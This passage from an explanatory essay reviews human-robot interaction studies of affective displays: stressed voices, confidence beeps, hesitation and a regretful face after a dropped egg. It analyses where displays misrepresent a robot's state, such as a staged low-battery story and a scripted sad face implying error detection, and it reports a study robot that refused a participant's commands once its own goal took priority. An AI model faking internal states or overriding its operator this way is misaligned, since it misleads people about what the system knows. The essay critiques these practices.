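U is the goal's urgency, TA is the time the software allots to the goal when adding it to the list, and TR is the time remaining. A goal allotted 180 seconds has an urgency of (180 − 120) / 180 = 0.33 after 60 seconds, 0.67 after 120 seconds, and 1 at the deadline. If the software can estimate how long the remaining work will take, TR is instead the time remaining minus that estimate. With 60 seconds left and 30 seconds of work to do, TR is 30 and urgency is 0.83.

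I is the goal's importance, B is the benefit of achieving it, and C is the cost of the actions it requires. AP and AN are the robot's levels of positive and negative affect, or mood, each a number from 0 to 1. Successes, such as parsing a sentence or finishing a series of actions, raise AP. AN rises after failures, such as missing a word or not completing a goal, and when the robot detects stress in a person's voice. Scheutz and colleagues intend the two levels as rough forecasts. Benefits count for more after a run of successes, and costs count for more after a run of failures.

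P is the goal's priority. Suppose a goal has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4. If AP is 0.6 and AN is 0.3, its importance is 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.8. If the goal has a 180-second limit, its priority doubles from 1.6 after one minute to 3.2 after two. After many failures, AP might be 0.3 and AN 0.9, so importance is 0.3 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6. Because importance is now negative, rising urgency lowers the priority, from −0.2 after one minute to −0.4 after two. Under this formula, a robot that has been failing becomes more likely to abandon a goal as time runs out.

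Each affect level changes according to

Δact/Δt = trig − act × (trig + dec)

The variable act is the current level of affect, and dec is a decay rate between 0 and 1. For positive affect, trig is 1 when a success occurs and 0 otherwise; for negative affect, it is 1 when a failure occurs and 0 otherwise. If dec is 0.1 and negative affect is 0.5, a failure raises it at a rate of 1 − 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.45, and without a failure it falls at a rate of 0.05. Affect here builds up nine times as fast as it fades, so a single failure influences the robot's choices for some time.

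Both levels are operational states because they help determine what the robot does next. They can also be inaccurate. Scheutz and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that loses its parcel without noticing. Its positive affect still rises when it completes the trip, much as the battery robot would droop on a full charge if its gauge were broken.

### A voice in three steps

The robot spoke through Festival, a speech synthesiser from the University of Edinburgh, with a filter that altered the speech to suit an emotion. To make the voice sound frightened, the filter raised the pitch, widened its range, sped up the speech and added jitter, an irregularity that makes a voice quiver. The changes in pitch and speed match those psychologists have found in people's voices during fear or panic.

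Urgency rises smoothly, but the filter could produce only a few voices, such as "half-frightened" and "frightened". A listener could hear that the robot had entered a more urgent stage, but not whether 110 or 70 seconds were left. The voice also depended on how urgent the robot's current goal was, not how important it was, so the robot could sound equally frightened whether the work was going well or badly.

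### Searching for a signal

Scheutz and colleagues tested this voice on 24 male students of computer science and engineering. Each student imagined that he was on a distant planet with a robot and had to find a place from which to transmit data to a spacecraft. The search took place in a room of about five by six metres. The robot's internal map had six signal peaks, ranging from 200 to 500 units, and the signal weakened by one unit per centimetre from each peak. Transmission needed more than 400 units. Only two peaks were that strong, and even a 500-unit peak was usable only within a metre.

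The student steered the robot with spoken commands such as "turn right" and "take a reading". He had practised beforehand for up to ten minutes, while the robot spoke only in a neutral voice.

One minute into the task, the robot told the student that its battery was somewhat low and they had to hurry. A minute later, it said the battery was very low and they had one minute left. At three minutes, it said the battery had died and the task had failed. The warnings followed a timetable, and Scheutz and colleagues included them to put the students under stress. If the software allotted the full 180 seconds to the goal, its urgency was 0.33 at the first warning and 0.67 at the second.

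All the students got the same warnings, but the robot's voice differed between three conditions:

- In the control condition, the voice stayed neutral.
- In the self condition, the robot's own urgency set the voice. It sounded stressed from the first warning and more so from the second, even when it was only reporting a signal strength.
- In the other condition, the voice became frightened for a while if the software detected stress in the student's speech after the first minute.

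To detect stress, the software compared the pitch of each word with the student's average pitch at the start, when he was presumably calm. It classed him as stressed if enough of his recent words were above that average. A student who raised his voice because the robot had misheard him would probably have counted as stressed too.

The frightened voice in the self condition signaled a real deadline, since the run did end at three minutes. But the robot's explanation, that its battery was running out, was staged. A student would naturally have taken the quiver as a sign of low charge, when the voice followed the clock. In Danaher's terms, the battery story was superficial state deception. As in a Wizard of Oz study, the experiment tested how people respond to the display, not how reliably it indicates low charge.

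### What the frightened voice changed

The warnings made the students feel more stressed. On average, they rated their stress at 3.70 for the start of the task and 5.67 for the time after the first warning. The increase did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.451). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions had no effect.

Scheutz and colleagues then compared how quickly the students finished and how many succeeded. They report F statistics for both, from which we can calculate how much of the variation between students the condition accounts for.

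| Comparison | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time, three conditions | 0.106 | 19 percent |
| Completion time, frightened voice against neutral voice | 0.038 | 18 percent |
| Success, three conditions | below 0.01 | 36 percent |

Completion time did not differ significantly between the three conditions at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it did when Scheutz and colleagues combined the self and other groups and compared them with the control group. The two analyses explain nearly the same share of the variation, so students in the self and other groups took about equally long on average. The three-way test gave a weaker result because it also allowed for a difference between those two groups, which was close to zero.

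Scheutz and colleagues attribute the weak result for time partly to the small sample and partly to how they timed failures. They recorded a student who never found a signal as taking slightly more than 180 seconds, with no further penalty, so success is probably the better measure. But they give no average times or success rates for the groups, and small samples tend to overestimate the share of variation explained, so it is hard to say how much the voice helped.

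Assignment to the groups was also no longer fully random. Scheutz and colleagues originally assigned seven students to each condition. Some students in the frightened-voice condition heard only the neutral voice, either because they finished before the robot could sound frightened or because the software never detected stress in their voices. Scheutz and colleagues moved these students into the control group and recruited three more.

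Students who finish within a minute are fast, so moving them to the control group should have improved its results and made the voice look less useful. The effect of moving students who never sounded stressed is harder to guess. They may have been calm because the search was going well, or because they had stopped trying. Scheutz and colleagues do not mention moving anyone out of the self condition, where a student who finished in the first minute would also have heard only the neutral voice. Any such student left there would have made the frightened voice look better than it was.

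### Information or pressure

A frightened voice could help a team in at least two ways. The person could learn from it that time is short, or they could feel pressured to hurry, as they might by a frightened colleague, even when there is no need. If the voice works by informing people, they are better off when it is honest. But a dishonest voice would pressure them just as well, and a company could use one to rush a customer.

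Students in the control condition knew that the robot had one minute left because it had told them so in words. The frightened voice in the self condition therefore added no new fact about the deadline, but it could still have reminded students of it. Every later reading in that condition came in the same stressed tone, and a student busy working out whether to turn left or right might have forgotten the time.

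The results of the other condition count against this explanation. In that condition the voice depended on how the student sounded, not on the time remaining, yet these students took about as long as those in the self condition. A frightened voice seems to have helped about as much when it was no guide to the deadline. The evidence is weak, though, because there were so few students. The robot also could not sound frightened in the first minute, so even in the other condition a frightened voice meant that some time had passed.

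The stress ratings are some evidence that the voice did not work by pressuring people, since those who heard it did not report a larger rise in stress than the control group. But participants rated how they felt after the first warning, when the voice was at most half-frightened, and the groups were too small to reveal anything but a large difference.

The students also could not have distinguished the voice in the self condition from a scripted one that changed at 60 and 120 seconds. To find out whether honesty mattered, an experimenter would need to vary the deadline from run to run and compare a voice that tracks the deadline with one that becomes frightened at random times. If the voice works by informing people, only the one that tracks the deadline should help.

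*Emotion Expression in HRI* argues that a robot's emotional expressions should follow conventions about what suits each moment in an activity, rather than the robot's internal state. A robot should therefore sound worried when the situation calls for it. Part of the paper's evidence is that people from different cultures judge a robot's expressions differently, which it argues would not happen if expressions simply revealed emotional states. But cultures could also have different rules for showing the same state. And even a robot that only follows convention must know what situation it is in. To sound worried as a deadline approaches, it has to check the time, so an expression that suits the situation may also reflect the robot's internal state.

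### A larger test without the battery story

Five years later, Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Disentangling the Effects of Robot Affect, Embodiment, and Autonomy*, ran a similar search task with 101 participants, 57 of them women. Each participant completed three trials of three and a half minutes and could transmit only in the final minute. Between commands, participants also solved multiplication problems, which represented measurements of rocks. The robot announced the remaining time every 30 seconds, so nobody had to infer it from the robot's tone.

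Schermerhorn and Scheutz independently varied the robot's voice, body and autonomy. For about half the participants, the voice sounded increasingly stressed as the deadline approached. Some participants worked with a real wheeled robot and others with a simulated one on a screen. Some robots only obeyed commands, while others could also search on their own.

For the autonomous robots, obeying the participant had a constant priority, while transmitting the data became more urgent as time passed. After about two minutes, transmitting took priority over obeying, and the robot began searching for the transmission point on its own. If the participant then told it to move, it refused and said, "I have to find the transmission point."

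Schermerhorn and Scheutz call the stressed voice "purely cosmetic" because it had no influence on what the robot decided or did. The voice still reflected the deadline accurately, since it became more stressed as time actually ran out, and this time the robot gave no false reason for the stress. But a participant who took the stress as a sign that the robot was about to act differently would have been right only about the autonomous robots.

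The voice made no significant difference to the number of successful transmissions, and it did not change how many commands people gave. Participants with an autonomous robot succeeded in 2.57 of three trials on average, and those whose robots only obeyed succeeded in 1.16. The sample was much larger than in 2006, so an effect as large as the earlier one should have been visible, at least in the second group, which had plenty of room to improve. The regular announcements may explain why the results differ. They often reminded everyone of the time, which would leave a stressed voice little to add if it works by reminding people. The earlier result may also have been a fluke.

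On a scale from 1 to 9, participants who heard the stressed voice were more confident than those who did not that the robot sounded as if it was expressing a mood (6.26 against 3.31) and that it was annoying (5.20 against 3.78). They also found it less cooperative. The annoyance was strongest with the real robot that could search for itself and with the simulated robot that could not. Schermerhorn and Scheutz suggest that a capable robot in the same room already makes the urgency plain by acting, so its stressed voice is only a distraction.

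Acting on its own made people more inclined to think the robot had moods even when it was silent, but sounding upset did not. Participants with autonomous robots rated this idea 4.03 out of 9, against 2.55 for the others. Both ratings are low, so few participants seem to have believed that the stress in the voice reflected a lasting state of the robot.

### Glances and shorter commands

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Affect and Embodiment* (2015), Donahue and Scheutz looked for effects that success rates might miss. They went back to recordings of 55 participants from this series of experiments and noted each gaze shift and command. The robot's voice sounded stressed in the last two minutes of each four-minute trial, and more stressed in the last minute. Donahue and Scheutz expected this to remind people that time was short, so that they would use fewer words.

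People who heard the stressed voice from the simulated robot used shorter commands than those who did not, averaging 1.79 words versus 2.14. With the real robot, commands were slightly longer when the voice sounded stressed, at 2.10 words versus 1.98, but Donahue and Scheutz do not list that difference as significant. If the voice worked only as a reminder, it should have shortened commands to both robots.

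Men and women also responded differently to the stressed voice. Men who heard it looked towards the robot less often while it was speaking than men who did not. Women who heard it looked more often than women who did not, although this difference fell just short of significance. All 24 students in the 2006 experiment were men, so even if its result is sound, it may not apply to women.

The stressed voice also seems to have affected people after the robot stopped using it. During the calm opening minutes of the first trial, people who would later hear the stressed voice behaved much like everyone else. In the calm openings of the second and third trials, those with the simulated robot shifted their gaze less than people who had never heard it sound stressed, while those with the real robot shifted their gaze more. Donahue and Scheutz made many such comparisons without correcting for their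 number, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

A neutral voice may be more informative to a person who has heard the robot sound stressed, just as an upright head is more informative to an owner who has seen the robot droop. If the robot usually sounds stressed near the deadline, a calm voice suggests that there is still time, so the person can stop checking. That would explain why people looked around less with the simulated robot, but not why they looked around more with the real one.

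## A falling beep that signals low confidence

The stressed voice in Scheutz's experiments depended on how much time was left, which any robot with a clock can measure. Confidence is harder to display, because the robot has to estimate it first and the estimate can be wrong. But people often need to know how confident a robot is, for example when they are taking directions from it.

Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues (2010), in *Proposing Artificial Subtle Expressions as an Intuitive Notification Methodology*, suggested that a robot could do this with a beep. People reveal a good deal through tiny changes of pitch, face and gaze. Copying those changes takes an expensive humanlike robot or avatar, and Komatsu and colleagues thought that a humanlike machine also leads people to expect too much of it. Their artificial subtle expressions are cheap, machine-like substitutes that have to meet four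 requirements:

- **Simple.** The expression uses a single channel, such as sound.
- **Complementary.** It accompanies a main message without getting in the way, and it means nothing without that message.
- **Intuitive.** People understand it with no prior knowledge of it.
- **Accurate.** It conveys the meaning its designer intended.

A designer can settle the first two during design, but the last two need an experiment. A beep can be "accurate", in the sense that it conveys what its designer intended, without being an honest signal, because the robot may have no confidence value at all.

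### The treasure hunt

Komatsu and colleagues made two half-second beeps. One stayed at 400 hertz, and the other fell from 400 to 250 hertz, a drop of about eight semitones. People in earlier experiments had taken falling sounds from a robot as negative, so the researchers meant the falling beep to signal low confidence.

Nineteen Japanese university students then played a video game that scrolled along a road with hills. In each of 20 rounds, one of three hills hid a coin worth 50 yen (about 50 US cents) towards stationery. A small Lego robot half a metre away suggested which hill hid the coin, and 0.2 seconds later it beeped. The beep was flat in ten rounds and falling in the other ten. The student could follow the suggestion or choose another hill. Nobody had told the students that the robot would beep or what the beeps meant.

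Komatsu and colleagues deliberately never showed students whether the chosen hill held the coin, and revealed their total only at the end. If the students had seen the result of each choice, they could have learned from experience what each beep meant, and the experiment would no longer have tested their intuition.

Afterwards, five students said they had understood the beeps at once. The other fourteen said they had not noticed any. The table gives the average number of suggestions rejected out of ten. Komatsu and colleagues report the first two rows, and the third follows from them.

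| Students | After the flat beep | After the falling beep |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 1.73 | 4.58 |
| The 14 who noticed no beeps | 2.28 | 3.43 |
| The 5 who noticed them | 0.2 | 7.8 |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Komatsu and colleagues were most impressed by the second difference because it suggests that people can act on a beep without being aware of it. But that effect is small, about one extra rejection in ten, and a student who half-heard the beeps might well have said in the interview afterwards that they hadn't noticed them. The five students who noticed the beeps account for 38 of the 54 extra rejections.

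### When rejecting a suggestion pays

The robot had no internal state to convey, although Komatsu and colleagues conclude that its beeps conveyed one "accurately and intuitively". An experimenter in the next room triggered its words and beeps, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The robot named the right hill in all 20 rounds, whichever beep followed, so every rejected suggestion cost the student a coin.

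A student who always followed the robot would have earned 20 coins. The average student lost 6.3 of them. The five who understood the beeps as the designers intended did worst, losing 8, while the fourteen who noticed nothing lost 5.7.

They would probably have been wrong to reject the suggestions even if the low confidence had been real. Let p be the probability that the robot's hill has the coin. A student who accepts the suggestion wins with probability p. A student who rejects it must choose between the other two hills with nothing to tell them apart, and wins with probability (1 − p)/2. Rejecting pays only if

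(1 − p) / 2 > p, which means p < 1/3

If p is 0.4, the suggestion is more likely to be wrong than right, but a student who accepts it still wins 40 percent of the time, and one who rejects it wins 30 percent. A robot that guesses at random is right a third of the time, and accepting and rejecting then do equally well, so rejecting helps only when the robot does worse than chance.

A robot with accurate estimates never does worse than chance if it names the hill it considers most likely, because its three probabilities add up to 1 and the largest is therefore at least one third. So the best response to an honest low-confidence beep in this game would have been to ignore it.

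The beep becomes useful once people have another source of information. If a student has seen a glint on another hill and gives that hill a probability q, rejecting the suggestion is the better choice whenever q is greater than p. Komatsu and colleagues planned to add the beeps to car navigation systems, where a driver who knows the streets may often have a better idea than a system with low confidence.

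### Calibration

The proof that a robot's best guess is right at least a third of the time assumed that its probabilities were accurate. The usual name for this property is calibration. A confidence display is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right:

P(right, given displayed confidence c) = c

If a calibrated robot makes a hundred suggestions with 70 percent confidence, about seventy are right. A robot is overconfident if only fifty are right and underconfident if ninety are. Komatsu's robot was right every time it gave the falling beep, so it was underconfident however the beep is interpreted. It is harder to say by how much, because a beep doesn't give a number. One listener may take it to mean "probably wrong" and another "slightly less sure than usual".

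A calibrated display can still be useless. A robot that guesses at random, is right one third of the time, and always reports a confidence of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its report doesn't help anyone tell a good suggestion from a bad one. To be useful, a display also has to differ between good and bad suggestions.

People seem to find miscalibration hard to spot without help. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measured how much people trusted the confidence scores of overconfident and underconfident AI systems. The average ratings were almost the same, at 4.92 and 4.91. When people had help judging calibration, the ratings fell to 4.18 and 4.26. Lower trust in miscalibrated scores seems appropriate, but trust in the underconfident system's predictions also fell, from 4.99 to 4.42. This was a mistake, because an underconfident system's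 predictions are better than its scores suggest.

### Beeps against humanlike voices

In a second treasure hunt, Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2012), in *How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?*, asked whether people forgive a misleading beep more easily than a misleading voice. This time the adviser was a car navigation system on the screen, and the twenty players saw at once whether they had found the coin. Each played the game three times, with the system expressing its confidence in a different way each time:

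- With beeps, it used the same flat and falling sounds as before.
- With tone of voice, it named the hill quickly with a falling intonation when confident, and slowly with a rising one, like a question, when not.
- With wording, it ended the suggestion with a Japanese phrase meaning "definitely" or one meaning "I guess so".

For half the players, confident suggestions were always right and doubtful ones always wrong. For the other half, both kinds were right half the time. After each game, players answered 18 questions about the system, such as whether it was reliable, likeable and polite. Total scores could range from 18 to 126.

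| Displayed confidence | Beeps | Tone of voice | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the results | 58.2 | 75.1 | 68.1 |
| Was worthless | 60.0 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

Players liked the humanlike expressions better than the beeps when the confidence was informative, and liked them less when it wasn't. Their opinion of the beeping system hardly changed. How the system expressed confidence made no significant difference to how often players took its advice, which suggests they weren't ignoring the beeps. But with only ten players in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

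The first group had good reason to reject doubtful suggestions. These were always wrong, so rejecting one left a one-in-two chance of finding the coin elsewhere. The group's system was still not calibrated. Its wording separated good suggestions from bad ones perfectly but greatly understated how unreliable the bad ones were, because people who say "I guess so" about a hill do not usually mean that the coin is certainly somewhere else.

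Komatsu and colleagues recommend beeps because no real system's confidence will always match its results, and beeps avoid frustrating people when the system fails. This advice suits the maker better than the user. In biologists' theory of honest signals, honesty depends on the penalty a cheat would face. Here the humanlike voice lost about 26 points for uninformative confidence in its tone and 20 for uninformative confidence in its wording, while the beep lost none. A company with an unreliable product would therefore benefit from choosing the beep, but its customers would be no better informed.

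### Hesitation

A robot can also show doubt by responding slowly. Terada, Yamada and colleagues (2013), in *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions*, had a mobile robot turn slowly towards a person before giving advice in which it had low confidence. They varied the delay and the slowness of the movement separately, and the delay contributed more to the effect. A delay is also practical because people can notice that the advice is late without looking at the robot. The same research group has also used lights, and Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2019), in *Vibrational Artificial Subtle Expressions to Convey System's Confidence Level to Users*, added a version that vibrates a smartphone.

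A robot may pause because it is unsure, because its processor is slow, because it is giving way to someone or because it has broken down, so a pause is an ambiguous signal. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) warn that people may take a pause for caution in one setting and for a malfunction in another. They add that robot arms and drones are harder to read than humanoid robots, whose bodies people can compare with their own.

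To find out what hesitation looks like on a robot arm, Bangalore Raghu and colleagues asked eleven dancers to guide one by hand towards a Jenga tower with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The start and target stayed the same, so only the manner of moving differed. The researchers recorded 66 of these movements, as well as movements of the dancers' own arms and bodies. They hope engineers will use the recordings to build a "hesitancy slider" that can make any reach look more or less hesitant.

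Such a slider would be as easy to fake as a droop, since a robot can hesitate when it is sure or move briskly when it is unsure. Moving briskly when unsure is more dangerous because it takes away the moment in which a person could have stepped in.

### Displays driven by a real estimate

Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, connected a robot's hesitation to a confidence value that the robot computed for itself. Their robot arm carried a magnet and moved Pentomino pieces, flat shapes made of five squares each, as a person asked for them in German. After each word, the software gave every piece on the table a probability of being the one the person meant. Its evidence E for a choice was the gap between the most probable piece and the runner-up. Before picking up a piece, the arm hovered over it for

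wait = 3 seconds × (1 − E)

If the best candidate had a probability of 0.60 and the next 0.25, E would be 0.35 and the arm would wait 1.95 seconds. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, it would wait only 0.45 seconds. The arm also moved more slowly when its average evidence so far was low. The delay gave the person time to object, and the robot could change course mid-action if they did.

For comparison, a second version of the robot computed the same confidence but kept a constant speed and always waited 1.5 seconds. Students watched videos of both versions and rated from 1 to 7 how confident the robot seemed. Hough and Schlangen had chosen pieces that the robot's vision software tended to confuse, such as green and blue ones, so that its confidence would vary.

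Eleven students' ratings of the hesitating robot had a correlation of 0.73 with the robot's own confidence value, compared with 0.40 for the other robot. The lower correlation was probably still above zero because both versions visibly changed their decisions when corrected. The students read the grounded display well, although eleven people rating the same eight clips is a small test.

The correlation shows that observers could infer the robot's internal confidence value, but that value might not have been calibrated, because a gap between two probabilities is not the probability of being right. When placing a piece, the robot used a timer instead of such a gap. Its evidence value stayed at 1 for four seconds after its last action, then fell to 0.05 over the next six, regardless of what it had heard. Some of its hesitation therefore reflected elapsed time, though Hough and Schlangen found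 this method good enough for simple commands.

A test of honesty would compare a truthful display with a false one, with everything else the same. *In a Silent Way* (McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison with a software drummer that improvised with live musicians. A neural network chose the drum part, and a cartoon face on a screen showed the network's confidence, calculated from its own probabilities. The face frowned and its eyes wandered when confidence was low, and it smiled and held the musician's gaze when confidence was high. Seven musicians played with this face, with an inverted one that smiled when confidence was low, and with a blank one. They knew that the face showed the drummer's confidence in its predictions, not a judgment of their playing.

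After each three-minute session, the musicians rated how absorbed they had been. The average was 4.00 out of 5 with the truthful face, 3.74 with the blank one and 3.57 with the inverted one. McCormack and colleagues report that the truthful face did significantly better than the inverted one. However, a paired t-test on the seven musicians' published scores gives a p-value of about 0.21. Four musicians scored higher with the truthful face, two scored lower and one gave both the same score. The three averages fall in the order expected if honesty helps, but the experiment is too small to establish that it does.

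The best evidence that a computed estimate helps people to decide comes from reports in words. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters. They could switch between driving the robot themselves and leaving it on autopilot at any time. For some participants, the robot first simulated the drive 100 times, weighed the good outcomes against the bad ones, and reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Other participants got reports chosen at random, and everyone also did some tasks without reports.

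Unlike the students in the treasure hunt, these participants had a real alternative to the robot's judgement. They began each task with 5 points, and lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater and 0.1 for each move they made themselves. Driving 30 moves by hand would lose them 3 points, so if it were perfectly safe, taking over would be the better choice when the autopilot's chance of failing was above 3/5. A report of low confidence could therefore change the best decision.

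Teams failed significantly less often with the computed reports than with no reports, though they also gave up on more tasks. People's stated trust in the robot hardly changed, so the reports seem to have helped them choose when to rely on it without making them more trusting overall. Conlon and colleagues did not test the computed reports against the random ones on this measure, so some of the benefit may have come from having any report to think about. Some robots' reports would also have been too optimistic, because the simulations assumed good driving but Conlon and colleagues made those robots choose at random in about half their moves.

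### Commitment and vigilance

A single scale from sure to unsure doesn't show how a robot responds to its uncertainty. An unsure robot may lean around an object for a better look or back away from it. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with two numbers, each from −1 to 1. Commitment measures how much the robot's movement goes into reaching its goal or withdrawing from it, and vigilance measures how much goes into watching and checking.

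Confidence has a commitment of 1 and a vigilance of −1, because the robot heads straight for its target without looking around. Curiosity scores 1 on both, hesitance is near 0 on both, and inactivity scores −1 on both. Fear has a commitment of −1 and a vigilance of 1. In this model, "fear" is a label for high uncertainty and no means of coping.

Bector and colleagues calculate the two numbers from Laban Effort, a system that movement specialists use to describe the quality of a movement:

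commitment = c₁ × weight + c₂ × time

vigilance = v₁ × flow − v₂ × space

Each of the four qualities runs from −1 to 1, and each pair of constants adds up to 1. Weight is high for forceful movements, time for sudden ones, flow for tightly controlled ones and space for those aimed directly at something. Commitment as defined here only loosely matches the everyday idea. With equal constants, a forceful but unhurried movement has a commitment of 0, the same value as hesitance, though few people would call a slow, firm push hesitant.

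For a robot arm, a more physical version of the model splits the hand's velocity into two parts. The part that changes the hand's distance from the target corresponds to commitment, and the part that carries it around the target corresponds to vigilance. If the hand is half a metre from a cup and moves straight towards it at 0.1 metres per second, all of its movement is progress. If it moves sideways at the same speed, it makes no progress, but its view of the cup rotates at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. Bector and colleagues build every expression from approaches, pauses, retreats, sideways probes, and twitches that move the arm without shifting the hand.

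They then tested whether people could recognise the states. Fifty-five people watched four animations of an arm reaching for the same target, described each in their own words, and chose a label from confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, none and other.

| Intended state | Pauses | Retreats | Other features | People who chose the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 0 | fast approach | 47 of 55 |
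| Curious | 2 | 0 | looks from 20° to the side | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | 5 | 3, slow | slow approach | 34 of 55 |
| Fearful | 4 | 1, abrupt | fast approach, shiver | 38 of 55 |

The intended label was the most common choice each time. Guessing would have produced about 9 correct answers out of 55, but the four animations played side by side, so people could have worked out some labels by elimination. When people described the hesitant arm in their own words, they most often called it "confused".

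In a second part, people compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature, such as the length of the pauses, and chose the one that expressed the state more strongly. They had a clear preference in 13 of the 20 pairs. For example, 54 people thought an arm that retreated five times looked more hesitant than one that retreated once, and only one person thought it looked less hesitant. A robot could therefore show degrees of doubt, which a calibrated display would require. Other features, such as a larger shiver or a sharper retreat, made no clear difference.

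The study tested only how people read the movements. Bector and colleagues set every pause and retreat by hand, and the animated arm had no camera and no uncertainty about its target. They leave computing a robot's commitment and vigilance from what it perceives to future work. With such a robot, the thirteen people who took the curious arm for a hesitant one might have interrupted it when it only needed a few more seconds to look. The fourteen who took the hesitant arm for a fearful one might have searched for a danger when the robot could not make out the object in front of it.

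## BERT2: a regretful face after a dropped egg

Unlike a beep that signals low confidence, a regretful face comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it can show a person that the robot has registered what went wrong. At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, a humanoid robot called BERT2 dropped an egg, looked sad and apologised. Most people who saw this preferred it to a robot that had dropped nothing.

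BERT2 had two arms and a face that combined a fixed humanlike shape with a digital display. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) asked whether such a robot could make up for its errors by being expressive.

### Three candidates for one job

Each participant stood beside BERT2 with a bowl and a whisk and pretended to make an omelette with polystyrene eggs. The robot handed over three eggs and a container of salt, then invited the participant to whisk. Hamacher and colleagues had everyone do this three times, with three supposed candidates for the job of kitchen assistant. All three were the same robot, and a cap on its head showed which candidate it was playing.

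- **BERT A** did not speak and dropped nothing.
- **BERT B** did not speak and dropped the third egg. It then tried again with a different handover, holding the egg out on its open palm instead of dropping it into the participant's hand.
- **BERT C** also dropped the third egg and made the same second attempt, but it talked. Before each handover it asked whether the participant was ready and waited for a "yes". After the drop it looked sad, said "I'm sorry" and warned that it would try something different.

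The order of the candidates varied between participants. BERT2 ran on its own, with no hidden operator. Twelve men and eleven women aged 22 to 72 took part, but Hamacher and colleagues discarded the data of two participants because robot malfunctions kept them from finishing.

The remaining 21 rated each candidate from 1 to 5 and chose one for the job.

| | BERT A | BERT B | BERT C |
|---|---|---|---|
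| Eggs dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Average trust | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Average frustration | 2.52 | 2.80 | 2.23 |
| People who chose it for the job | 6 | 0 | 15 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, C did significantly better than B on satisfaction, trust and frustration, and A did significantly better than B on trust. A and C did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

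The fifteen-to-six split in favor of C is not conclusive, because a split at least that uneven would turn up about 8 percent of the time if people had no preference between A and C. Average trust in C was also below the middle of the scale, so people preferred C without trusting it much.

C took about two minutes, or 50 percent, longer than the other candidates, partly because its speech recognition caused problems in at least nine of the 21 sessions. One man had to say "yes" four times before C let go of an egg. Even so, participants felt significantly less rushed with C than with A, and some thought A was slower. All six participants who chose A gave its robustness as the reason.

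C failed in one of four handovers and A failed in none of three, yet people trusted them about equally. Their similar trust could be reasonable if C's behaviour after the drop showed that it could catch and correct its own errors.

### What the sad face added

C differed from B in its questions, apology, warning and expression, so the experiment can't show how much of C's success came from its face. The questions might explain some of it. One participant who chose C described being nervous with the silent robots about when to hold out a hand. Hamacher and colleagues didn't include a candidate that talked without dropping an egg, or one that talked and dropped an egg without looking sorry.

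In their video recordings, at least six people visibly reacted to the apology and the sad look, and three seemed to copy the expression. One participant said afterwards, "You see the face and just go 'awww!'" But two observers who independently coded a tenth of the footage reached an agreement of 0.250, which Hamacher and colleagues call low. They therefore used the videos to illustrate and question the ratings, and did not analyse all of the footage systematically.

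An earlier experiment tested reactions without words. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) showed 273 people online animations of a robot called PR2 as it opened a door, delivered a drink, showed someone into a room or asked for help with its plug. Some viewers saw the robot raise its torso and roll off briskly after a success, or sink and slump away after a failure. Others saw no reaction. Reacting made the robot seem smarter by about as much as succeeding did. On a seven-point scale, robots that reacted scored 4.72 and those that didn't scored 3.86, while robots that succeeded scored 4.74 and those that failed scored 3.86.

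*The Robot That Showed Remorse* (Pompe, Velner and Truong, 2022) came closer to isolating regret. A small humanoid robot, Nao, won people's trust, misheard them, and then either apologised with a display of remorse, apologised without one, or did not apologise. Remorse tended to restore the most trust, but the sample was small. The differences in what people believed about the robot were not significant, and the difference in how they behaved towards it was only just significant.

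*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger fall and recovery in trust. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and counted the bricks left in storage. The robot succeeded, then failed by design, then showed a sad face on a small screen, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the brick-fetching task, average trust out of 100 fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44 percent of the loss. In the counting task the recovery was 38 percent.

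Every participant saw the sad face, so some of that trust might have come back anyway as people calmed down. After the apology, ratings of the robot's warmth rose to the high 70s, above their starting level, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. People seem to have taken the apology mainly as evidence that the robot was pleasant, and a sad face is poor evidence of anything more before the robot has tried again.

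### A real drop and a programmed sorrow

BERT2 really dropped an egg, and the participant had to wait for another, but the rest of the episode was scripted. The programmers decided in advance that B and C would drop the third egg and switch to the open palm, and that C would look sad. No sensor reading triggered the sad face, so it gave no evidence that BERT2 could detect a dropped egg.

Participants could not see this. One explained that C's speech "let me know when he realized that he had dropped the egg". Another said the silent candidate, B, "seemed to be able to learn to be better" because its second handover looked cleverer than its first. Hamacher and colleagues write that the face alerted people that the robot "knew" it had made a mistake, with the word in quotation marks. The University of Bristol's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones*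 (2016) likewise suggests that the sad face probably reassured people that the robot "knew". The robot signalled a capacity for noticing errors that its program did not have, which is superficial state deception in Danaher's terms.

The face always accompanied a dropped egg, which made it a reliable signal of one, but this is a weak defence because the participant had just watched the egg fall. The useful information was that the robot had noticed the drop, and would notice again if it dropped something while the participant wasn't looking.

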